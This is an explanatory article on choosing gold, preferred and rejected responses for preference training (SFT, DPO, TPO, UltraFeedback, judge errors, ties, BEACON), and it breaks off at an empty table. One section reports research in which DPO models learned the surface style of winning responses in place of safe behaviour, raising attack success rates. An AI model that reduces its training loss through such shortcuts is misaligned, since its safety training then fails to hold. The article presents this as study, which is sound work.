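# Training language models on ranked responses: choosing the gold, preferred and rejected answers

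## Ranked responses, preference pairs and preference triples

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, and repeats until the response is complete. Developers usually first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, then post-train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Training on ranked responses is part of post-training. A judge orders several responses to the same prompt from best to worst, and developers train the model on that order. The judge can be a person, a language model, or a reward model, which developers train to give each response a number for its quality.

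Most training methods take a pair of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and cannot use a whole ranking. A few take a triple, which adds a gold response for the model to imitate. Anyone training on ranked responses therefore has to choose which responses to use and in what role.

An invented example will serve throughout. The prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?", and a judge has scored four responses out of ten:

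- Response A (8.5) covers the breakdown of green chlorophyll, the yellow pigments that this uncovers, and the red pigments that some trees make in autumn.
- Response B (7.5) is correct about chlorophyll and the yellow pigments but omits the red ones.
- Response C (6.0) consists of a remark that leaves lose their green when the weather turns cold.
- Response D (4.0) attributes the colour to rust.

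### Log-probability and supervised fine-tuning

Models handle text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below one is inconveniently tiny, so researchers take logarithms (natural ones here) and add:

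$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the response's log-probability. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. A response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of about −21 even if each token has a probability of 0.9. Length alone lowers the log-probability, so it does not measure quality, and comparing the raw values of two responses can be misleading.

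Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of responses that developers supply. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts went into a model's training, describes it as teaching the model to imitate a well-crafted target response, token by token. The loss, the number that training tries to make smaller, is the average negative log-probability of the targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

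SFT needs only examples that show what a good response looks like, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. It doesn't need scores or bad responses. A developer who fine-tunes on response A doesn't use B, C or D. The rust explanation becomes less likely only to the extent that raising the probability of A lowers the probability of everything else.

### The Bradley-Terry model

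Good responses to imitate are expensive because somebody competent has to write them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Training on such judgements requires an assumption about how the quality of two responses affects which one is preferred.

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves for rating sports teams and chess players. Each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another is

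$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose one point on the judge's scale equals one unit of Bradley-Terry score. Then A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats D with probability 0.97, and A beats D with probability 0.99. This is a strong assumption, because nothing guarantees that a ten-point scale has the right units. If a point were worth only half a unit, the ranking would stay the same, but A would beat B with probability 0.62 and D with probability 0.90.

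In practice, researchers observe which responses won and find the scores that make those results most probable under the model. (The Plackett-Luce model does the same for a ranking of more than two responses.) Developers fit a reward model this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method of training on preferences. Rafailov and colleagues divide that method into three phases: supervised fine-tuning, fitting the reward model to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates new responses and training makes those with a high reward more likely.

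### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with the fresh responses. The argument for it begins with the reinforcement-learning phase. There, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen model, a copy of the starting model whose parameters never change. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

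$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen one. $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But the equation also works in the other direction, as a formula for the reward:

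$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for two responses to one prompt. Under Bradley-Terry only the difference of the rewards counts, and the awkward term cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference, written entirely in quantities that a computer can work out from the two models. The part of the reward without $Z(x)$, computed for the model in training, is the response's implicit score:

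$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO trains the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under these scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
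- $y_w$ is the preferred response (w for "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "loser").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen model.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks. A larger value keeps the trained model closer to the frozen one.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

Before the first step, the trained and frozen models are identical, so both implicit scores are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. This is true of every pair, whatever the lengths of its responses. In one pair, A is preferred and D is rejected, with $\beta$ at 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of D by 8, the implicit scores differ by 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

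The loss would also be 0.31 if A had *fallen* by 5 and D by 15, because DPO rewards a wider gap between the two responses, whether or not the preferred one becomes more likely. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for a widely used implementation, training typically widens the gap by making the rejected response less likely rather than by making the preferred one more likely. A response can therefore be preferred in every pair and still become less likely.

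The size of each update depends on the probability that the model's implicit scores still give to the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues show that this probability acts as a weight on the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to the parameters. For A and D, the weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.27 when the loss is 0.31. When the researchers removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

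The formula doesn't include the judge's scores. The loss treats a pair 4.5 points apart (A and D) the same as a pair 1.5 points apart (B and C), with one response as the winner and the other as the loser. A developer who uses plain DPO can therefore take the size of a score gap into account only when choosing the pairs.

### Two stages, and a proposal to merge them

DPO normally follows SFT. Rafailov and colleagues generate the pairs with an SFT model, then use that model as both the starting point for DPO and the frozen reference model. If the model that produced the pairs isn't available, they recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that the frozen model more closely resembles the missing one. Each preferred response is then used twice, first as a target for SFT and then as the preferred answer in a DPO pair.

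Separate SFT and DPO stages are still common. *WildTrace*, from October 2026, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of a modern recipe. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models that train on it, the SFT stage covered about 4 billion tokens. The DPO stage took most of its settings from OLMo 3, an openly documented model, but cut the maximum length of an example from 8,192 tokens to 2,048. This left 87 per cent of the responses whole and made training nine times faster, so each DPO run took five hours on six GPUs. When DPO runs are this short, producing a better model would be a stronger reason to merge the stages than saving a run.

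Amir Saeidi and three co-authors proposed the merger in May 2024 under the name Triple Preference Optimization (TPO). In the revised version, *Triple Preference Optimization* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues argue that DPO improves instruction-following but damages reasoning, and that it is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes and to the size of the training set. Their loss compares two responses and adds a term for imitating a third, gold response, all in one step and without a frozen model. The evidence for these claims comes from comparisons run by the method's inventors.

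TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training, includes an implementation of TPO. Kashif Rasul, a co-author of the journal version, contributed it, so it is not an independent reimplementation. The *TRL documentation* still lists TPO among the experimental trainers, whereas DPO is in the main library.

TPO also stands for Thought Preference Optimization, which *Thinking LLMs* (2024) introduced in October 2024. That method trains a model to write out its thoughts before it responds. It samples several outputs per instruction and trains on preferences among them, judging only the final responses. It assumes that no example thoughts are available to imitate, so it has no counterpart to the gold response. From here on, TPO always means the triple method.

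### The three roles

A triple consists of three responses to one prompt, and each has a different effect on training:

- The gold response is the one the model imitates. Training raises its log-probability outright, as in SFT.
- The preferred response is the winner of a comparison. Training raises its log-probability relative to that of the rejected response, which leaves open whether it rises at all.
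- The rejected response is the loser of that comparison, and training lowers its log-probability relative to the preferred one.

In TRL the field names are "reference", "chosen" and "rejected". Here "reference" means the gold response, not the frozen model that many papers call the "reference model", which TPO does not use. In the example on the library's *TPO Trainer* page, the prompt is "The sky is", the gold response is "a beautiful shade of blue", the preferred response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". The preferred response is correct but plainer than the gold response, which the model should copy.

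In the original assignment, described on the same page, the highest-scoring response is gold, the second-highest is preferred and the lowest is rejected. Among the four responses about autumn leaves, A is therefore gold, B is preferred, D is rejected and C has no role.

### How much of a ranking a pair or a triple uses

Four responses ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst give six pairwise orderings: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, $K$ ranked responses give $K(K-1)/2$ orderings. The judges for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that popularised training on human rankings, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 orderings.

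Three of the six orderings (A over B, B over C and C over D) imply the other three, so the six are not separate pieces of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that in the InstructGPT work, scattering comparisons from the same prompt through the training data made the reward model overfit. Because these comparisons are highly correlated, the model fit the particular prompts too closely. Developers therefore usually keep all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch and average them. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would weigh six times as much as a prompt with four.

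So a recipe that discards most of the orderings throws away less than the count suggests, but it does throw something away. Here is what three common recipes take from the example:

| Recipe | Response to imitate | Ordering used | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-against-worst pair | none | A over D | B and C |
| SFT on the best response, then the same pair | A | A over D | B and C |
| Triple | A | B over D | C |

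The triple, like the pair, uses only one ordering, and a less extreme one, since B and D lie 3.5 points apart and A and D 4.5. It never compares A with another response, so the judge's preference for A over B affects only the choice of A as the response to imitate. The triple adds that response to a bare pair, but a developer who has already fine-tuned on A has it too. If TPO does better than the two-stage recipe in the middle row, the cause must be the use of B instead of A as the winner, the imitation of A during the comparison instead of before it, or the absence of the frozen model.

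## Collecting and ranking the responses

To choose a gold, a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, a developer first needs several responses and a judge to rank them. The responses can come from a mix of models, from one model that answers the same prompt several times, or partly from people who correct a model's work. The source of the responses and the choice of judge determine what a ranked set costs and which mistakes end up in it.

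### Several models, with GPT-4 as the judge

Human comparisons take more time and money than most open-source developers have. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, therefore gave the judging to GPT-4. They built their dataset in four steps:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
2. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to open models with 7 billion parameters. Each model answered under an extra instruction, for example to be truthful, so that the responses would vary more.
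3. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of each mark, saw the four responses to a prompt together and had to justify its scores.
4. In a separate pass, GPT-4 read each response on its own, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

The third step alone produced about a million scores, one per criterion for each of 255,864 responses, which is more than any team of annotators could produce on an academic budget.

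The last two steps give two possible rankings of the same four responses. To compare them, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the four separate criteria and another on the overall scores, mixing in the same human data both times. They measured how often each model picked the response that people had preferred. On three of the four test sets, the difference was at most one percentage point. On the fourth, a set of comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project that was not used in training, the model trained on separate criteria scored 65.2 per cent and the other 62.0. The researchers suggest that separate criteria are more precise, and that a judge that sees all four responses at once applies a more consistent standard. Saeidi and colleagues nevertheless used an overall score when they picked triples from UltraFeedback.

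GPT-4 also has biases. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can favour a response because of its position in the list, its length or its style. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes rated its own responses.

### Several samples from one model, with a reward model as the judge

Responses from 17 other models may differ greatly from what the model in training would write, so training adjusts the probability of text that the model would rarely produce anyway. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper that introduces a variant of DPO without the frozen model, reduces this mismatch by using responses from the starting model. This instruction-tuned model answered each UltraFeedback prompt five times at a temperature of 0.8, which makes its choice of words partly random. PairRM, an openly available reward model, then scored the five responses. The highest-scoring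 one became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

This method is cheap. Sixty thousand prompts need about 300,000 generated responses, and a developer can run both the generator and the reward model without paying for GPT-4. Its weak point is the reward model. When Meng and colleagues ranked the same responses with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, the trained models improved significantly.

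The set ranked by ArmoRM also supplied the triples for some of the TPO experiments. Saeidi and colleagues left it out of the others because their analysis found it noisier than UltraFeedback.

Published accounts differ on which model generated these responses. Saeidi and colleagues name a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Meng and colleagues describe using the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. Saeidi and colleagues went on to train an instruction-tuned model, so if their description is right, that model learned from a closely related model's responses, not its own.

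### Human rankings and human edits

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked whole lists of responses. Ranking nine responses means reading nine texts, whereas judging all 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72. Ranking is still slow, and contractors have to be paid to do it for every new set of prompts.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's annotators compared two responses, usually from different versions of the model, and rated on a four-level scale how much better the chosen one was. For some prompts they then improved the chosen response, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. This produced a three-level ranking, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

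This has the same form as a triple, with a human-corrected response on top, but Meta used the third level to train its reward model, which learned to score the edited response above the other two. It then used that model to pick the best of several sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning. The edits therefore reached the language model indirectly, through the reward model's scores, and the recipe doesn't test whether a language model gains from imitating an edited response while learning from a comparison of the other two.

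Editing a response costs more than ranking several, but the edited response can be better than any the models produced.

### Judge errors

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three students on 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. Each judge could call a win, a loss or a tie, so random answers would agree 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 per cent of the time on average, and with the majority of the three 68.6 per cent of the time. The students agreed with one another only 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore a difference of opinion between judges, which would remain if a single person replaced GPT-4.

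Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the students came from errors by GPT-4. An expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning questions, which included code, mathematics and logic. Judging the responses against those answers gave shares of wins, ties and losses close to the students'. GPT-4 had given the model under test fewer ties and more losses, so GPT-4 sometimes declared a winner when both responses were right or both were wrong.

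Scoring errors are most likely to reverse the order of adjacent responses in the ranking. Suppose the scores in the autumn-leaves example are correct, and a second judge's scores have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. This judge would place B above A in 24 per cent of cases and C above B in 14 per cent, but D above B in fewer than 1 per cent. A best-against-worst pair (A over D) and the comparison inside the triple (B over D) would therefore almost always be in the right order, but the judge would wrongly prefer B to A as the gold response about a quarter of the time.

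Five samples from one model tend to be more alike than responses from four different models. Their true scores are therefore usually closer together, so an equally accurate judge puts more of them in the wrong order.

### Ties

Judges often give two responses the same score. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *TODO* that 17.0 per cent of all pairs in UltraFeedback have identical scores, as do 12.1 per cent in a popular version that Hugging Face cut down to one pair per prompt. They also found that people declared a tie in 29.4 per cent of a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

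The cut-down version labels one response in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, even when their scores are tied. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses correctly say that she was a dancer and choreographer and founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. The main differences are the order of the facts and a line in the preferred response that reads "Confidence: 95%".

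DPO doesn't use the judge's scores, so it treats such a pair exactly like A and D, and raises the probability of one response relative to the other even though they are equally good. If the model learns anything from the pair, it learns to add a confidence figure.

Guo and colleagues change the Bradley-Terry model so that a tie is a possible result. Write $\mu$ for the difference between the two implicit scores and $\alpha$ for a positive margin that the developer picks. Then

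$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\mu - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-\mu - \alpha)$$

and whatever probability remains belongs to the tie. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, two responses with equal implicit scores tie with probability 0.24, and each wins with probability 0.38. Training on a tied pair makes the tie more probable. It changes nothing when the implicit scores are already equal, and otherwise it pulls them together.

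The researchers tested this on training sets of 20,000 pairs, in which ties made up 0 to 30 per cent. One measure was MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that a GPT-4 model marks out of ten. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the score after DPO fell steadily from 6.46 without ties to 6.14 with 30 per cent ties. The new method scored higher at every proportion of ties, but its score also fell, from 6.74 to 6.24. For Llama 3 8B, the new method's score peaked at 20 per cent ties. The case against labelling ties as wins is therefore stronger than the case for training on ties at all, because a Mistral developer would have got the best MT-Bench score by discarding them.

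A tie at the top of a ranking is also a problem for a triple, because the scores don't determine which response the model should imitate and which should be the preferred one. Saeidi and colleagues avoided this in UltraFeedback by requiring a 0.5-point gap between the scores of the different roles. Meta similarly filtered the human data for Llama 3, keeping only pairs in which the annotator had marked the winner as clearly better.

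### Recognising the author instead of the quality

A model can learn the wrong thing from a correct ranking. If GPT-4 wrote every preferred response and a small model wrote every rejected one, any habit specific to GPT-4 predicts which response is preferred as reliably as quality does. The model being trained can then reduce its loss by copying that habit instead of writing better responses.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied this problem in safety training. They took six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and fine-tuned each on a mix of general and safety data. They then applied DPO to pairs for the same 10,000 prompts, varying only the source of the responses:

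- **Self-generated pairs:** the model answered each prompt several times, and a reward model picked the best and the worst response.
- **Pooled pairs:** a reward model picked the best and worst from the responses of 6 or 11 models.
- **Direct pairs:** the preferred response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the human-preferred side of the original dataset. The rejected one came from the model in training.

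A seventh model-by-model comparison used the original labelled pairs as a baseline. To measure safety, the researchers sent each trained model harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated 100 responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and each 5 counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was lowest with self-generated pairs, higher with pooled pairs, and highest with direct pairs.

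The training loss suggests why. On pairs with GPT-4o as the winner, it dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. DPO's gradient then has almost no weight left, so the model learns little more from those pairs. On self-generated pairs the loss fell slowly. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface features of the winning responses rather than what makes a response safe. They infer this from the loss curves and the classifier, but it fits the results across their models, where attack rates varied with how easily the classifier separated the winning and losing responses.

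The penalty appeared only in safety. On five tests of knowledge and common sense, the source of the responses made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 whichever pairs it trained on. Multiple-choice tests like these may not detect a change in how a model writes.

UltraFeedback takes responses to each prompt from four randomly chosen models, so its pairs resemble the pooled pairs more than the direct ones. Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from the same family in the pool, so that responses in one family's style would appear among both the good and the bad. A developer can check whether this worked by training a linear classifier to tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones. If the classifier separates them easily, the model in training probably can too.

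For a triple, the check applies to the preferred and rejected responses, because the loss compares only those two. The gold response could come from a stronger model without creating an easy shortcut in that comparison. However, Wang and colleagues trained only on pairs, so their results don't show that such a triple would be safe.

### How many responses to draw

The best response improves as more are drawn, but the gain shrinks quickly. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 2 responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 1.03 for 4 responses, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses from UltraLM, a 13-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 76.5 per cent with one response to 84.6 per cent with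 two. Another 14 responses added only 6.9 percentage points.

Drawing a fixed number of responses per prompt wastes effort on prompts where every response is about equally good. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding when to stop on each prompt. The rule aims to maximize the expected value of $z_K - cK$, where $K$ is the number of responses drawn, $z_K$ is the best reward among them and $c$ is the penalty for each response, in units of reward.

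If the distribution of rewards were known, with density $f$, the developer would compare the expected improvement over the current best reward $z$ with the price, and draw again as long as

$$\int_z^\infty (r - z)\, f(r)\, dr > c$$

If the developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each response drawn, and a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the developer should stop at the first response whose reward is at least 0.9 above the mean. This takes 5.4 draws on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25 above the mean, and reaching it takes 3.2 draws on average.

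Nobody knows the reward distribution in advance, so BEACON starts with three responses, the minimum it needs to estimate the mean and spread, and updates the estimate after each new response. It looks up the expected gain from another response in a precomputed table, and stops when the gain is too small to justify generating one or when it reaches a maximum, such as 32 responses. The rule assumes that the rewards are roughly normal and that the reward model is accurate.

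Wan and colleagues compared it with always drawing 32 responses and keeping the best. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the judge, the results on competition mathematics were as follows:

| Model that answers | Average number of responses with BEACON | Accuracy with BEACON | Accuracy with 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.8 | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 | 54.0% | 55.2% |
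| Grok-3-Mini | 5.0 | 94.8% | 95.5% |

Saving responses this way adds waiting time, because each decision depends on the previous response. Drawing four responses at a time made the process 2.3 times faster for the Llama model and raised the average number drawn only to 17.2.

The researchers also used the rule to collect DPO pairs. Over seven rounds, Qwen2.5 7B answered mathematics problems and was trained on the best and worst response to each. Accuracy was similar to that of a baseline with 16 responses per problem, while the number of responses BEACON needed fell from round to round. But BEACON's rewards, unlike the baseline's, also took into account whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stopping early from the effect of knowing the right answer.

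BEACON also searches only for the best response, so it doesn't help a developer find a clearly bad one to reject. It replaces extremely low rewards with the average when it updates its estimate, so that a few terrible responses don't distort the search. Because it stops early when the rewards are close together, the prompts with the fewest responses often have the smallest score gaps. If a prompt has only three responses, all of them have to go into the triple, and a small error by the judge can reverse their order.

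## Turning a ranking into a gold, a preferred and a rejected response

Once a judge has scored the responses to a prompt, a short program can assign the gold, preferred and rejected roles. It needs one rule for picking a response for each role and another for prompts whose scores are so close that their order is doubtful.

### The selection rule for triples

Saeidi and colleagues built triples from UltraFeedback using GPT-4's overall scores. Their procedure for one prompt is:

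1. Sort the responses by score.
2. Make the highest-scoring response the gold response.
3. Make the second-highest the preferred response.
4. Make the lowest the rejected response.
5. Check that the gold response scores at least 0.5 points more than the preferred one, and the preferred one at least 0.5 points more than the rejected one.

The autumn-leaves triple (A, B and D) has gaps of 1.0 and 3.5 points, so it passes the check. The triple would be the same for any response C score between 4.0 and 7.5.

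A half-point minimum gap makes sense for marks out of ten, but reward models have no fixed scale, so half a point can be a large gap for one and a trivial gap for another. In their experiments with instruction-tuned models, Saeidi and colleagues applied steps 1 to 4 to ArmoRM's scores. They describe no minimum gap there and trained on all 60,000 prompts. To apply a similar check to a reward model, a developer could set the minimum as a fraction of the usual spread of scores among responses to the same prompt.

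### Tied and nearly tied scores

Suppose another prompt has four responses, E, F, G and H, with scores of 8.5, 8.5, 8.0 and 3.0. Three are good and one is bad. The procedure picks E as gold, F as preferred and H as rejected, and the check fails because E and F have the same score. The developer then has three options.

The simplest option is to drop the prompt, but this discards a clear training signal, since all three good responses beat H by at least five points.

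Another option is to accept the tie and train on E, F and H anyway. The loss never compares the gold response with the preferred one, so a tie between them doesn't teach the model a false preference. Saeidi and colleagues found that TPO worked about as well on such triples. The developer still has to choose which tied response becomes gold. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so if the dataset always lists one model's responses first, that model would supply the gold response in every tie. Choosing at random avoids this. UltraFeedback also has separate scores for four criteria, and their average could break the tie.

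The last option is to move down the list and make G the preferred response. The gaps are then 0.5 and 5.0 points, which is just enough. But G may not be worse than E. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of one point would put two responses in the wrong order 36 per cent of the time if their true scores were 0.5 points apart.

Saeidi and colleagues say only that they processed the data to ensure the 0.5-point difference. That could mean dropping prompts without that gap or choosing a response further down the list. For this prompt, accepting the tie seems best because it keeps a very clear comparison (F over H) and loses almost nothing.

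A tie at the bottom of the ranking is more serious. If the scores are 8.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.0, the preferred and rejected responses have the same score, and the preference term would teach the model to favour one of them for no reason. Moving down the list doesn't help, because the remaining responses also score 3.0. The prompt can't supply a triple, so the developer can either drop it or use an ordinary pair, with the 8.0 response preferred over one of the 3.0 responses.

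### What the half-point check removes

The check removed a third of UltraFeedback, cutting it from 60,000 examples to 40,000. Guo and colleagues found ties in only 17.0 per cent of the dataset's pairs, but a triple has to pass two comparisons, one of them between the top two responses, which are usually closer together than two picked at random.

The check is also weak. If a judge gives only whole and half points, a minimum gap of 0.5 removes only exact ties. A prompt with scores of 8.0, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.0 would pass, although all four scores are within one point of each other. The judge with one-point errors would put the preferred and rejected responses in the wrong order 36 per cent of the time. With a minimum gap of two points, it would do so at most 8 per cent of the time.

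Saeidi and colleagues report that requiring a wider gap between the gold and the preferred response leaves only 10,000 examples, but they do not specify the width. They list the best size for both gaps as an open question, and their results suggest that 10,000 triples would be enough to investigate it. Llama 3 8B trained on a random 10,000 of the filtered triples solved 52.2 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, compared with 51.2 per cent when trained on all 40,000. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, it scored 31.2 per cent with 10,000 triples and 32.9 per cent with 40,000.

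If the judge swaps the preferred and rejected responses, training pushes the model in the wrong direction, whereas swapping the gold and preferred responses only makes the model imitate the slightly weaker of two good responses. It would therefore be sensible to ask for a wide gap between preferred and rejected and a small one, or none, between gold and preferred. Saeidi and colleagues tried a wider gap between gold and preferred, where it seems to matter less.

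The check also removes prompts that nearly every model answers well or nearly every model gets wrong, and keeps those that separate strong models from weak ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that pairs with small score gaps are widespread in UltraFeedback, and argues that they are useful if developers train on them in the right way. If that is correct, the discarded third contained useful training data.

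### Rules that build pairs

Developers who use DPO start from the same kind of ranked set, but they need only two responses for each comparison.

The most common rule prefers the best response and rejects the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, call this the conventional practice, and Meng and colleagues used it to build the SimPO datasets from five responses per prompt. In the autumn leaves example, it prefers A and rejects D, the pair with the widest gap in the ranking. It also works for E to H, where it prefers either of the responses that scored 8.5 and rejects H. The rule works less well when a developer draws many responses per prompt, because the worst can be too bad to make a good rejected response.

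Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used a different rule in *Zephyr* to train a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They took the UltraFeedback response with the highest average score as the preferred one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three to make the pairs more diverse and the training task harder. A would therefore be paired with B, C or D, each with a probability of one third.

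Their paper describes the rule in two ways. In one place the rejected response is any of the remaining three, and in another it is a random response with a lower score. The difference matters for E to H, because under the first description F can be rejected in a pair with E, although both have 8.5. The tied pairs that Guo and colleagues found in Hugging Face's one-pair-per-prompt version of UltraFeedback fit the first description better.

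Tunstall and colleagues also averaged GPT-4's scores over the separate criteria, whereas Saeidi and colleagues used its overall score. The average and the overall score can give different best responses among the four, so the choice of score can change which responses become gold, preferred and rejected, even under the same selection rule.

Curry-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes several pairs from each prompt and trains on them in order of difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out the three stages for four ranked responses, here with the autumn-leaves scores:

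| Stage | Pair | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A over D | 4.5 |
| Medium | A over C | 2.5 |
| Hard | A over B | 1.0 |

The model trains on the easy pairs from all prompts, then on the medium pairs, then on the hard ones. The best response wins all three of a prompt's comparisons, so the pairs don't show how B, C and D rank against each other.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* objects that the rule ranks difficulty only within a prompt. A prompt with scores of 8.0, 8.0, 7.5 and 7.5 has an "easy" pair with a gap of 0.5 points, which is narrower than the gap in the "hard" pair for the autumn leaves. The training stages therefore mix easy and difficult pairs, and Curry-DPO shuffles the pairs within each stage. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* instead measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between its two scores, so a developer can compare pairs across the whole dataset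 if the judge applies the same standard to every prompt.

*STAGE* (2026), a paper on training for several kinds of preference at once, adapts Curry-DPO as a baseline. The preferred response always comes from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters in the first stage, 8 billion in the second and 30 billion in the third. Model size replaces the judge's score, so no judge is needed. But because every preferred response comes from the same model, the model in training could learn to recognise the 235-billion-parameter model's style, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The larger model also doesn't give the better answer to every prompt, and without a judge, the pairs where it gives the worse one go undetected.

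In research from 2025 and 2026, the usual way to make pairs is still to match the best response with the worst. Xiao and colleagues and Wan and colleagues do this in their experiments, and Wang and colleagues do it in their self-generated and pooled pairs.

### Expected positions on a bell curve

A ranking shows which response is best but not how good it is. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is possible to calculate where each rank falls on average. Measure scores in standard deviations from the mean, and write $\varphi$ for the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ for the share of it that lies below a given value. The expected position of the $k$-th highest of $n$ responses is

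$$e_{k:n} = \frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-k}\,\big[1-\Phi(x)\big]^{k-1}\,dx$$

The density $\varphi(x)$ applies to the response that lands at $x$. The two powers give the probability that $n-k$ responses land below it and $k-1$ above it, and the fraction is the number of ways to divide the responses into these groups. The curve is symmetric, so on average the lowest response is as far below the mean as the highest is above it.

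| Responses per prompt | Highest (gold) | Second-highest (preferred) | Lowest (rejected) | Gap, gold to preferred | Gap, preferred to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
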